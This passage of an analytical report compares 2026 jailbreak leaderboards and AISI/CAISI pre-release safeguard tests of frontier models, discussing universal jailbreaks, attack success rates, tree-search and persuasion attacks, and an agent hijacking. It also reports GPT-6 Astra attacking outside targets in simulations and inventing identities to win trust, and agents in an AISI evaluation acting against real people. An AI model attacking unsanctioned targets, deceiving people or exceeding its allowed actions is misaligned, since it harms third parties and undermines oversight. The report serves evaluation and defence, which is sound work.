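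| Model | Universal share of random variants | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 6.3% | 5.0% to 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8% | 1.1% to 2.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each | 0% | 0% to 0.4% |

The intervals don't overlap, so chance can't explain the order of these three rows. But chance could easily hide a difference between Claude and GPT. If one in every 1,000 variants worked on a model, a sample of 1,000 would still contain no working variants 37% of the time.

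With more than 100 million possible variants, 0.38% would still be at least 380,000 universal jailbreaks. The result shows that random search is an inefficient way to find them, but it doesn't rule them out.

This calculation doesn't work for the expert's 500 variants, because they aren't a random sample. Their failure is still informative, because most of the same variants worked on Grok, so the red-teamer clearly knew how to make effective ones.

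None of this puts an upper limit on the success rate of adaptive attacks. Timm and colleagues left them out because of the cost, but noted that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. FAR.AI's zero for GPT-5.6 Sol is compatible with the universal cyber jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute found, because the institute's testers could change their approach when an attack failed.

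### The Minimal Standard

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires developers to deploy safeguards that stop any known or easily discovered jailbreak of the kinds in FAR.AI's collection from reliably producing usable help in the five domains. FAR.AI argues that failing to meet the standard is inexcusable, because other developers already stop these attacks with publicly described defences, but it doesn't regard meeting the standard as proof of security.

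FAR.AI recommends several such defences, including separate filters on requests and replies, monitoring of the model's private reasoning, and classifiers applied to its internal activations. It also wants developers to test combinations of jailbreak techniques, since a model that resists each technique alone may still fail when they are combined.

This seems a reasonable minimum, and governments could use it when they buy AI systems, as FAR.AI suggests. But it will become a weaker test as developers prepare for it. FAR.AI gave frontier companies an unredacted version of the report to help them fix the problems it had found. A developer could train against the techniques in that version and pass the next edition without making its models much more robust to new ones. FAR.AI could check for this with the attacks it kept out of the test.

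### How Grok can refuse almost everything and still be easy to break

xAI's account of Grok differs sharply from FAR.AI's. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes the model as refusing almost all harmful requests in chat, "even under adversarial attack". The company, now called SpaceXAI, also covers refusals of weapons requests in its later *Grok 4.5 Model Card*.

Low compliance rates are compatible with FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.5. Without a jailbreak, Grok complied with 15 of FAR.AI's 360 requests, even though FAR.AI asked each one ten times and counted a single compliant reply as a failure. The other three models did better, complying with at most one request each, but Grok still refused about 96% of the requests.

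An average over many jailbreaks can look just as good, even when some of them work reliably. Suppose that FAR.AI's 63 universal jailbreaks each worked on 80% of requests and the other 937 random variants never worked. Grok would comply about 5% of the time overall, and a developer could truthfully report that it refused 95% of adversarial requests. But an attacker who found one of the 63 could reuse it and succeed on 80% of requests.

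xAI's test of Grok 4.20 also used different attacks. It applied an internal set of single-turn jailbreak templates and measured whether they made the model answer requests it would otherwise have refused. FAR.AI's variants could include follow-up messages, and its expert combined techniques known to work well. To reconcile the two kinds of result, a developer would need to publish the success rate of its best template as well as the average.

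### 0DIN's ranking of exposed models

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in the same month 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings* listed GPT-5.6 as the third most exposed model. Of 0DIN's 1,697 automated attacks ("probes") on GPT-5.6, 617 (36%) succeeded. Only Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick had higher attack success rates, at 62% and 46%.

When a researcher submits a new jailbreak, 0DIN tries it on all the models in its programme and pays the researcher if any model reaches a test score of 70% or more. 0DIN then turns validated jailbreaks into probes that it can run on other models. Its probes are therefore attacks that people have already used successfully, whereas FAR.AI's random variants include many combinations that nobody would expect to work.

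The two tests also differ in what they count. FAR.AI requires a single attack to work on 75% of the weapons or hacking requests in a domain. 0DIN reports the share of its probes that succeeded and doesn't break its ranking down by type of harm. If many probes ask for less dangerous material, GPT-5.6 could fail hundreds of them without giving any help with weapons. A large difference between domains wouldn't be surprising, because OpenAI concentrates its strongest safeguards on biology and cyber.

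0DIN doesn't specify which of the three GPT-5.6 models it tested either, whereas FAR.AI tested only Sol.

#### Different numbers of probes

GPT-5.6's position in the ranking is also uncertain because 0DIN had run more probes on it than on the other four models in the top five, which received 1,385 each. GPT-5.4 failed 492 of its probes, a rate that also rounds to 36%.

Suppose GPT-5.6 faced the same 1,385 probes and 312 newer ones. It would have failed 305 of the shared probes (22%) if all the new ones succeeded, and 617 (45%) if none did. GPT-5.6 could therefore be much more robust than GPT-5.4 or much less, and readers can't tell which from 0DIN's totals. Publishing scores on the shared probes would solve this.

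By September, GPT-5.6 was no longer in the top five, where the lowest success rate was 14%. Either it had improved a great deal or 0DIN had stopped listing it. GPT-5.4 was now first, with the same 492 successes in 1,385 probes, so 0DIN had probably not tested it again.

The average success rate across all models also fell, from 18.0% in July to 7.2% in September. Much of this fall may come from changes in the list rather than from models becoming safer. Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model, is unlikely to have become so much safer in two months, so it probably left the ranking. If the other three models that dropped out of the top five left too, their departure would account for about three quarters of the fall in the total number of successful attacks.

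#### The same contrast for Claude

0DIN and FAR.AI also differ on Claude. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 of 0DIN's existing jailbreaks worked on Claude Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or Opus 4.8.

Both sets of results suggest that Anthropic has strong safeguards. Hall's figures also show that people could still jailbreak the models in some ways. However, 0DIN's testing of Fable 5 ended early when Anthropic suspended access to the model, so 11 is a minimum, and the fall from 91 may partly reflect less testing.

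#### Another company's ranking

F5, which sells security products, publishes a ranking that agreed with FAR.AI's in August 2026. According to F5's *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* (2026), Claude Fable 5 entered at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. A later edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* places the newer Grok 4.7 third. A buyer relying on the August result would have outdated information about Grok, although the ranking alone doesn't show whether Grok's safeguards improved or the test changed.

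The same edition ranks GPT-5.4 as the fourth most secure model, while in September 0DIN ranked it as the most exposed. Both rankings list GPT-5.4, so the disagreement is more likely to come from differences in attacks, settings or scoring than from a change of model.

### The gap between ordinary use and attack

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, measures how much worse a model does when someone tries to jailbreak it. It grades the model's replies to harmful requests, first without jailbreaks and then with them, using the same rubric. MLCommons calls the difference between the two scores the "Resilience Gap".

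MLCommons reports that none of the 39 models tested in version 0.5 did as well under attack as on ordinary requests. This is a good reason not to treat an ordinary safety score as a measure of robustness, since a model can learn to refuse a plainly worded request without learning to recognise a disguised version of it.

The gap between a model's safety scores on ordinary requests and on jailbreaks can mislead when it is the only figure compared. In a hypothetical comparison, model A gives safe replies to 98% of ordinary requests and 88% of jailbreaks, while model B gives safe replies to 75% of ordinary requests and 70% of jailbreaks. Model B has the smaller gap because it already handles many ordinary requests unsafely, but it gives unsafe replies to 30% of jailbreaks, compared with 12% for model A. The score under attack is therefore more useful to buyers, while developers can use the gap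 to check whether they are overestimating safety under attack based on ordinary tests.

MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which covers text models, reports that no system earned a safety grade of Excellent and that three earned Very Good. Buyers can't make much use of the published results yet, because MLCommons removed the models' names.

### Ranking hosted and downloadable models together

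The newest leaderboards cover many more models than FAR.AI's. Gray Swan has tested 54 models on automated benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse, using private sets of single-turn and multi-turn attacks. In November 2026, a single attempt against GPT-6.2 Astra had a 1.4% chance of succeeding for chemical weapons and a 2.9% chance for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the chances were 5.7% and 6.2%.

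Both models did slightly worse in biology, whereas FAR.AI found biology to be the strongest domain for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models and attacks differ, so this doesn't show that biological safeguards have weakened, but it is a reason not to generalize from a leaderboard's finding about one domain. Readers also can't tell from Gray Swan's rates whether the successful attempts share one reusable jailbreak or each exploit a different weakness.

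*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced a Safety Index of 56 models on December 1, 2026. The index combines four public tests with a new one that uses common jailbreak techniques. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services but runs open-weight models itself, without classifiers, so the ranking compares some models that have outer safeguards with others that have none.

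Artificial Analysis chose this setup to imitate a motivated attacker, who can download an open-weight model and run it without the classifiers. This is the right comparison for anyone worried about which models criminals could misuse. It is less useful for a hospital that wants to run an open-weight model behind its own filters, because the score may greatly understate the safety of the hospital's system.

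The index also counts answers to harmless requests, but it gives more weight to refusing harmful ones. A single score can still hide large differences in safety. If refusals of harmful requests counted twice as much as harmless answers, a model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 99% of harmless ones would score 93. A model that refused 99% and answered 81% would get the same score, although the first model would comply with harmful requests ten times as often.

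## What the UK and US institutes test before release

Two government institutes, AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States, regularly test advanced models before public release. Developers give them access that few other outsiders get, and neither institute sells AI models. But developers cooperate voluntarily, and the public often learns the institutes' findings from the developer.

### The joint reports of 2024

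In April 2024 the UK and US institutes, then both called AI Safety Institutes, agreed to test models together. They published a joint report on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and another on OpenAI's o1 in December, according to AISI's blog.

Only the Claude report included a test of safeguards. The testers attacked a pre-release version of the model with jailbreaks that were already public, which in most cases got past its built-in safeguards. An ordinary attacker could have done much the same after launch, which isn't true of most later tests. Deeper access has since made the institutes better at finding weaknesses, but it has also made it harder to tell from their results what a criminal could do.

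Some press accounts of this period are misleading. Raconteur, a business magazine, calls Claude's guardrails "less robust" in a comparison with o1, but the o1 report covered only capabilities and has no safeguard result to compare. Raconteur also credits AISI with 1.8 million attempts to break 22 anonymised models, which produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. These figures match the Gray Swan challenge that AISI sponsored in 2025, in which members of the public attacked the models, so they are weak evidence about AISI's own red team.

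### How publication has changed

AISI's blog lists no later joint report on a named American model. What the public learns now depends mostly on what the institutes tested.

AISI usually names the model when it publishes results on hacking ability, as it did in 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, among others. Its most detailed jailbreak measurements are in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems but doesn't name the models it compares.

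Safeguard test results that name the model mostly come from developers. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described their work with the institutes, in disclosures summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon. AISI and CAISI attacked several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks. Anthropic then changed the classifiers' architecture as well as improving individual filters.

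There are sensible reasons for this arrangement. Naming a model that takes ten minutes to jailbreak would tell criminals which one to use, and a developer that expected bad publicity might stop offering deep access. But it means that buyers can't use AISI's anonymised measurements to choose between products, and that developers often write the public summary of tests in which their own safeguards failed.

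### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

AISI mainly measures robustness by how long an expert red-teamer needs to find a universal jailbreak. Davies describes such a jailbreak as a "recipe" for consistently getting harmful, accurate information out of a model. It has to keep working over the many exchanges that a harmful project requires.

AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it has tested, so a pass-or-fail test would give them all the same result. Measuring how long it takes to find the jailbreak can still distinguish a system that fails at once from one that resists for a day, which is a big advantage over measuring an attack success rate.

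AISI and Davies have published three comparisons.

| What differed | Harder to break | Easier to break | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, both attacked on biological misuse | Over 7 hours | 10 minutes | 40 |
| Type of harm, on one model | About 5 hours for biological misuse | 10 minutes for other harms | 30 |
| Closed models and open-weight models | Closed | Open-weight | 15 |

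AISI suggests that defences vary so much between types of harm partly because some classifiers cover only one kind of misuse. Requests with few legitimate uses are also easier to block without annoying ordinary customers. Coverage can be patchy even within one type of harm, and AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

#### What the "40x" compares

AISI's best-known figure is the roughly fortyfold difference in the first row. In the ten-minute test, the red-teamer found and applied a vulnerability that was already public, while in the seven-hour test the team had to develop a new jailbreak. Only the seven-hour figure therefore includes the work of discovering a vulnerability.

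The comparison still has some value. The testers would presumably have used a public jailbreak on the second model if one had worked, so its developer had at least blocked that route. But a system that took seven hours to break could take minutes the next day if somebody published the jailbreak. It would stay that easy until the developer noticed and fixed the problem. The developer of an open-weight model couldn't fix copies that people had already downloaded.

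The figure also may not show how much progress AI companies made in six months, because AISI doesn't say whether the two models came from the same company. Its report shows that two recent models from different companies can take very different amounts of time to jailbreak in biology. If the two tests in the first row also involved different companies, much of the gap could reflect how much each company invested.

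#### How much one measurement can show

AISI gives one time to the first universal jailbreak for each model. If a red-teamer finds such jailbreaks at a constant average rate, that time varies a lot by chance. The times for two equally robust models would then differ by a factor of 42 or more, as ten minutes and seven hours do, in about 5% of comparisons. At 95% confidence, the second model's average time is between 1.1 and about 1,600 times the first model's.

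The evidence is stronger than this calculation implies, because we also know that only one of the two tests needed a new method. "Much harder to break" is still a fair summary, but "40 times harder" is too precise. Having several red-teamers work separately on each model would give a much better estimate, though few experts can do this work.

The definition of success may also differ between AISI's comparisons. For the fortyfold figure, the attack had to get the model to comply with a high share of harmful requests. AISI warns that this doesn't measure whether the answers were accurate or usable by a novice. For its comparisons across companies, harms and types of access, AISI required answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This standard is stricter because some jailbreaks make a model less competent. AISI also says the two attacks behind the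 fortyfold figure performed similarly, so a difference in their quality probably doesn't explain the gap.

#### The attackers change too

The times taken to break two models are comparable only if the attackers are equally skilled. AISI's testers gain experience with each model they break, so later models face more skilled attackers. The fortyfold figure would therefore underestimate how much the safeguards had improved.

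A developer might give AISI more information about a later system, which would shorten the search for jailbreaks even if the safeguards were stronger. In February 2026, AISI published an automated black-box attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so expert hours may become a less complete measure of the effort an attack takes.

AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts, but this is less reassuring if many novices try. Suppose novices need about 700 hours on average, 100 times as long as the expert did, and 1,000 of them each try for one hour. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − e^(−1000/700), or about 76%. If someone who succeeds shares the jailbreak, the others don't need to find their own.

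AISI regards expert time as a rough measure. It says its report is meant to show broad trends, not to benchmark particular models or developers. It argues that safeguards delay the moment when a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives defenders time to prepare, but it doesn't claim that they can prevent all misuse. On this view, a safeguard that takes every new attacker several hours to break can be worth having even though experts always get through. The argument is weaker if attackers can reuse one another's work.

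### GPT-5.5: a fix that AISI couldn't check

In spring 2026, AISI published a safeguard result for GPT-5.5. AISI experts spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity. Digital Watch reports that the jailbreak produced prohibited content for all the malicious queries OpenAI had provided, including when the model worked as an agent over several turns.

Because OpenAI chose the queries, it couldn't object that AISI had broken a rule the safeguards were never meant to enforce. But the word "universal" therefore applies only to OpenAI's list. Success on ten queries would be much weaker evidence than success on several hundred, and testing with a list that left out some kinds of attack would provide no evidence about them.

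OpenAI then updated its safeguards and gave AISI a version to test, but a configuration fault prevented AISI from checking whether the final fix worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the safeguards before this update, and AISI's testing does not establish whether the jailbreak still worked on the released model.

Six hours is probably an improvement for cybersecurity, because AISI often found jailbreaks outside biology much easier to develop in 2025. The size of the improvement is unclear, because the "other harms" that took ten minutes may not have included hacking, and the model tested in that case may have come from another company.

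### GPT-5.6: a jailbreak in every round

According to OpenAI's system card, AISI tested GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in several rounds before the July 2026 launch and found universal jailbreaks in every round. An article by the security vendor Penligent, *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, adds that the testers developed some of them within hours. The jailbreaks supported long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The model also appeared to do about as well on public hacking benchmarks with the jailbreaks as without them.

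AISI's results suggest that skilled attackers could find jailbreaks reliable enough for long hacking tasks, which would weaken OpenAI's argument that such tasks give its safeguards many chances to stop an attack. If the steps are independent, a jailbreak has to pass each one about 99.7% of the time to get through 200 steps half the time.

OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the attacks that AISI reported. That makes those attacks less useful to criminals, but the testers found a new jailbreak in each round, which suggests there were more to find. It would help to know how long each jailbreak took to find. If the first took two hours and the last took forty, the repairs were making the system much harder to break, whereas about two hours in every round would mean OpenAI was mostly removing individual attacks.

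AISI's experts seem to have achieved more against GPT-5.6 in a few hours of work than FAR.AI did with its prepared attacks or OpenAI did with 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searching.

OpenAI opens the system card with the six most important things to know about the release. One is that its safeguard testing was "more intensive than for any earlier release". The list mentions external testers and the 700,000 GPU-hours spent looking for universal jailbreaks, but leaves out that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round.

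### GPT-6: hacking ability and unrequested attacks

AISI's published findings on the GPT-6 series mostly cover what the models can do and what they do without being asked, with much less on how hard the models are to jailbreak.

OpenAI names no government tester in its account of jailbreak testing for GPT-6 Astra. The finding that no jailbreak met OpenAI's criteria comes from four private firms. AISI may have tested Astra's safeguards without publishing the result, but the firms' failure to find a qualifying jailbreak is not a substitute for a test by AISI, whose team had broken GPT-5.6 in every round.

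#### Attacks that nobody requested

Before Astra's release, AISI tested whether the model would attack outside targets during a hacking exercise. It simulated difficult exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models stood in for the network, so Astra couldn't harm anyone. AISI also turned off the cyber classifiers because they might have blocked the behaviour it wanted to measure.

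When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). For example, it wrote malicious code for a simulated open-source project and invented identities to win the developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

No user was trying to get around the safeguards, so none of this is a jailbreak. The 12% also isn't an estimate of what happens in the public product, where the classifiers are on and most users aren't running hacking exercises. Astra might not act this way outside a simulation, since it often considered that its surroundings might be fake and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in them. AISI is running further experiments on this, and notes that models from other developers had wrongly called parts of their environment simulated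 before attacking real targets.

OpenAI summarized these results in the system card on September 3 without comparing them with results from older models. On September 28, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) added that Astra had carried out such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

OpenAI got the opposite result in its own tests. In one, it hid tempting targets around very difficult hacking problems to see whether a model would attack them instead of solving the assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Both findings can be true, since OpenAI's test offered a shortcut inside the exercise and AISI's offered an apparent route to the internet. But at launch, readers of the system card could see only that Astra had done better than its predecessor on OpenAI's test, not that it had done worse on AISI's.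 AISI may not have finished the comparison in time.

The card also draws on AISI's work on how well Astra can solve problems without writing out its reasoning. The length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. This matters for safeguards because some of OpenAI's monitors check the model's written reasoning, and they have less of it to check if the model can do more without writing it out.

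#### A network with no planted way in

In December 2026, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI had put the network's design through a security review and hadn't planted a way to break in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra also beat the network, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

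AISI disabled the cyber safeguards for this test, so the results measure the models' capability rather than their robustness. The test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had planned.

The test does help show what an attacker could do if the safeguards fail. AISI's jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 appeared to preserve most of the model's hacking ability. If someone found an equally good jailbreak for GPT-6.2 Astra, the results with safeguards off would be a reasonable guide to what that person could do. A complete assessment would measure both how long it takes to get past the safeguards and how capable the model is afterwards, but Zero Energy gives only the capability results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

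### What CAISI receives and what it publishes

CAISI's agreements with developers let it test models before release. It signed the first ones, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024 under its old name. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so it now has agreements with most of the leading American developers.

Under these agreements, developers often give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards. This is the right setup for testing whether a model could help someone develop a weapon or attack critical infrastructure. A foreign government that stole the weights, for example, might not face the refusals that customers do.

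The claim that the US government tested a model before release is weak evidence of robustness without details of the setup. It could mean that CAISI tried to jailbreak the finished product, that it measured the capabilities of a version nobody can buy, or both. A signed testing agreement is even weaker evidence. Less than three months after Google DeepMind and xAI signed theirs, FAR.AI reported cheap universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. CAISI may not have tested those versions, or may have found the same weaknesses and reported them privately. Either way, buyers can't infer from a signed agreement that a developer's safeguards are strong.

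CAISI publishes some work under its own name, including its analysis of the Gray Swan prompt injection competition and its assessments of Chinese models. It wrote one of the assessments, on Kimi K3's hacking ability, with AISI. Both institutes have also made public statements about Claude Fable 5. But the public has learned about most of CAISI's work on the safeguards of American models from the developers.

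The clearest example is CAISI's 2025 testing of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities that, under certain conditions, could let an attacker remotely control the computer during a session and impersonate the user. Its attack combined ordinary software flaws with a hijacking of the AI agent and worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

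This attack targets the user, so a jailbreak score wouldn't have measured it. It also relied partly on flaws in the software around the model, which a developer wouldn't find by sending the model harmful prompts. At a 50% success rate, an attacker who could make four independent attempts would succeed at least once about 94% of the time.

This account reflects well on OpenAI, which may be one reason the company was willing to publish it. We can't know whether CAISI has found other vulnerabilities that developers took longer to fix or chose not to mention, so the published cases are poor evidence of how often CAISI finds serious problems or how quickly companies usually respond.

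The UK institute has also been widening its access. It announced a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026 that covers safeguard testing. If it reports on those companies' safeguards as it did on GPT-5.5's, outsiders may learn more about them from the UK institute than from the US one.

### Access in each test

OpenAI gave AISI the deepest access that a developer has described, for testing the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. It provided unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policies on biological misuse, and helpful-only models. It let the testers read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitored conversations. It switched off some safeguards and account enforcement so that AISI could attack parts of the system separately.

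Access to a monitor's reasoning and to a helpful-only model saves testers time. The reasoning shows them why the monitor blocked an attempt, whereas a customer would see only a refusal. The helpful-only model gives them a baseline for judging a jailbreak. If the jailbroken model's answers are much worse than the helpful-only model's, the attack has damaged the model's abilities as well as its refusals.

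The table compares the access in the main tests with what an ordinary attacker could get.

| Test | What the institute had | Could an ordinary attacker have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | A pre-release model with its built-in safeguards, and public jailbreaks | Yes, once the model was out |
| Classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | Several versions of the classifiers | Only the version in use at the time |
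| Biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Prototypes, helpful-only models, internal policies, the monitors' reasoning, and some safeguards switched off | No |
| CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Not stated | Unclear |
| Cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, 2026 | OpenAI's list of forbidden queries and successive versions of the safeguards | Not the list or the earlier versions |
| Cyber safeguards of GPT-5.6, 2026 | Pre-launch safeguards over several rounds; other details not stated | Unclear |
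| Unrequested attacks by GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | The model without cyber classifiers, and its private reasoning | No |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 2026 | The models without cyber safeguards | Not without getting past the safeguards |

Special access shortens the search for a jailbreak, and testers may need it to find one, but the jailbreak may then work for anyone who can type it into the consumer app. A "no" in the last column therefore doesn't mean that ordinary users are safe from what the institute found.

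Disabled enforcement, by contrast, can hide obstacles that real attackers would face. Suppose a jailbreak takes 400 failed attempts to develop and the developer bans an account after 20 of them on average. An outsider would need about 20 accounts, and might have to pay or verify an identity for each one. AISI's testers could make the same 400 attempts without interruption, so the hours they report would not reflect the effort and expense of getting new accounts.

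Institutes could measure the difference by rerunning each finished jailbreak through an ordinary customer account, with every safeguard on and no help from the developer. They could then report how many harmful requests the model answered before the developer noticed. That number may matter more to a criminal planning a long project than how many hours an expert needed to find the jailbreak.

Giving testers models without safeguards also carries risks. In 2026 AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It has since tightened the security of its test environments. Developers may become more cautious about which versions they hand over, and institutes may rely more on full simulations like the one AISI used for Astra. Simulations are safer, but the Astra test showed that a model may behave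 differently if it suspects it is in one.

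## Whether the order of models survives a change of attack or access

A ranking of models comes from one set of attacks and one kind of access. People often read it as a fact about the models themselves, which is reasonable only if the order would stay much the same under other attacks or with deeper access. Several 2026 studies tested the same models in more than one way, and the order often changed.

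### Three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 by the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I). The institute tested the models through an API gateway, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An uncensored open-weight model wrote the attacks. An automatic scorer flagged possible successes, and five models from five companies then judged the flagged replies. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of the five classified the reply as harmful.

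Two kinds of attack ran in full against all three models. In tree search, the attacking model writes several versions of a request and uses the target's replies to develop the most promising ones. In one-shot persuasion, it rewords the request once, without feedback from the target.

| Attack success rate | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 5.02% | 8.52% | 8.75% |
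| Persuasion | 0.42% | 3.00% | 7.63% |
| Both combined | 2.72% | 5.76% | 8.19% |
| Tree search, empty replies excluded | 9.74% | 10.13% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, empty replies excluded | 0.69% | 3.07% | 9.50% |

The denominators in the first three rows match because each model faced all 7,826 requests under each attack, or 15,652 attempts per model. But one tree-search "attempt" is a whole search that can involve many prompts, while a persuasion attempt is a single prompt. The combined rate is the average of the two attacks' rates, so it doesn't describe any particular attacker.

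Franco also reports total harmful replies of 1,315 for Opus 4.8, 620 for Fable 5 and 1,282 for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's slightly lower total isn't comparable with Opus 4.8's, because Opus 4.8 faced four kinds of attack and Fable 5.1 only two.

Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 under both shared attacks, so no way of weighting the two attacks could reverse their order. Fable 5.1's last place is less certain. Tree search broke Fable 5.1 on 685 requests and Opus 4.8 on 667, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so Fable 5.1 is clearly behind Opus 4.8 only because of the persuasion results.

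#### Prompts that got no answer

The models often returned an empty reply. Opus 4.8 answered 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 76.4% and Fable 5 56.1%. Under tree search, Opus 4.8 is level with Fable 5.1 when empty replies are counted, but with Fable 5 when they are excluded. Under persuasion, the gaps stay wide either way, and Fable 5.1's rate is about 14 times Fable 5's even among answered prompts.

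Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under tree search comes largely from declining to reply. That may be right, but an empty reply still gives an attacker nothing. Franco doesn't say whether the empty replies came from the model or from a separate filter. If a filter produced them, excluding them leaves a working safeguard out of the score.

The answered-only rates also compare the models on different requests. If Fable 5 doesn't answer the most obviously harmful prompts, the ones it does answer will be better disguised on average, which makes it look weaker than it would on the prompts Opus 4.8 answered. The rates over all attempts are therefore a better guide to how much protection a user of each product gets, while the answered-only rates are more useful to a developer who wants to know where that protection comes from.

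#### A different attacker for Fable 5.1

AI4I used Qwen3-32B to attack Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and some months later used the newer Qwen3.8-27B to attack Fable 5.1. Some of the higher attack success rate against Fable 5.1 could therefore come from a better attacker.

Franco argues that a stronger attacker can't explain everything, because it should raise success rates about equally for every kind of attack. The gap between the two Fable models is very large under persuasion but, according to Franco, "exactly zero" under tree search once empty replies are excluded. However, Franco's own table lists different rates for the two models, 9.74% and 12.07%. The assumption that a stronger attacker helps all attacks equally is also doubtful. Persuasion gets only one try, so it may depend more on how well the attacker writes than a search that can recover from a bad first attempt.

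Another of Franco's arguments is more convincing. On child-safety requests, the success rate of tree search fell from 10.17% against Fable 5 to 5.49% against Fable 5.1, and a stronger attacker shouldn't lower that rate. But this shows only that Fable 5.1 improved in that category.

The scorer for tree search also changed. The panel confirmed 93.8% of the replies flagged in Fable 5.1's tree search, compared with 59.9% for Fable 5, so the new scorer seems to have been stricter. It may have discarded some real successes against Fable 5.1 before the panel saw them.

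Franco considers the direction of the change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 defensible but not its exact size, which seems fair because Fable 5.1 faced a newer attacker. Running that attacker on Fable 5 would settle the matter, but AI4I hasn't done so. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 doesn't have this problem, because both faced the same attacker.

#### How many judges must agree

The order also depends on the panel's voting rule.

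| Judges who must call a reply harmful | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 4.45% | 10.39% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 | 4.13% | 9.91% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 | 3.53% | 8.68% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 | 2.72% | 5.76% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 0.82% | 1.37% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 is the most robust under every voting rule. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 are roughly level if one or two votes are enough to count an attack as successful, but if all five judges must agree, attacks succeed three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Opus 4.8. The stricter scorer may explain part of this pattern, since it would have removed borderline replies from Fable 5.1's results but not from Opus 4.8's.

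The judges differed a lot. GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of the flagged replies harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rated only 20.0% harmful. Because Gemini rated so few replies harmful, reaching "four out of five" usually required all four other judges to agree.

#### Different harms

The order changes again with the type of harm. In cybersecurity, the combined success rate of attacks was 9.24% against Opus 4.8, 1.17% against Fable 5.1 and 0.28% against Fable 5. On criminal and economic requests, Fable 5.1 was the weakest at 13.5%, compared with about 8.2% for Opus 4.8. A company would therefore be better off with Fable 5.1 than Opus 4.8 if it worries mostly about hacking, but with Opus 4.8 if it worries mostly about fraud. Even Fable 5, the strongest of the three in cybersecurity, was the weakest on misinformation, where attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time.

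Franco also attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in two other ways. One used static disguises, such as encoding the request, which succeeded on 0.17% of 46,956 attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. A benchmark made only of these attacks would make both models look almost perfectly robust.

The other attack rewrote a single prompt after each refusal. It succeeded 7.66% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 4.70% against Fable 5, but the runs were incomplete and covered different requests. Both runs were complete for ethical and social harms, where the attack succeeded more often against Fable 5 (9.2%) than against Opus 4.8 (6.4%). This difference could reflect a real weakness in Fable 5 or be a chance result among many comparisons.

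### One prompt or a conversation

In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) compared 15 closed models using 2,006 single prompts per model and, separately, attacks that adapted over several turns of conversation. The rates for seven of the models show how much the order changed between the two kinds of attack.

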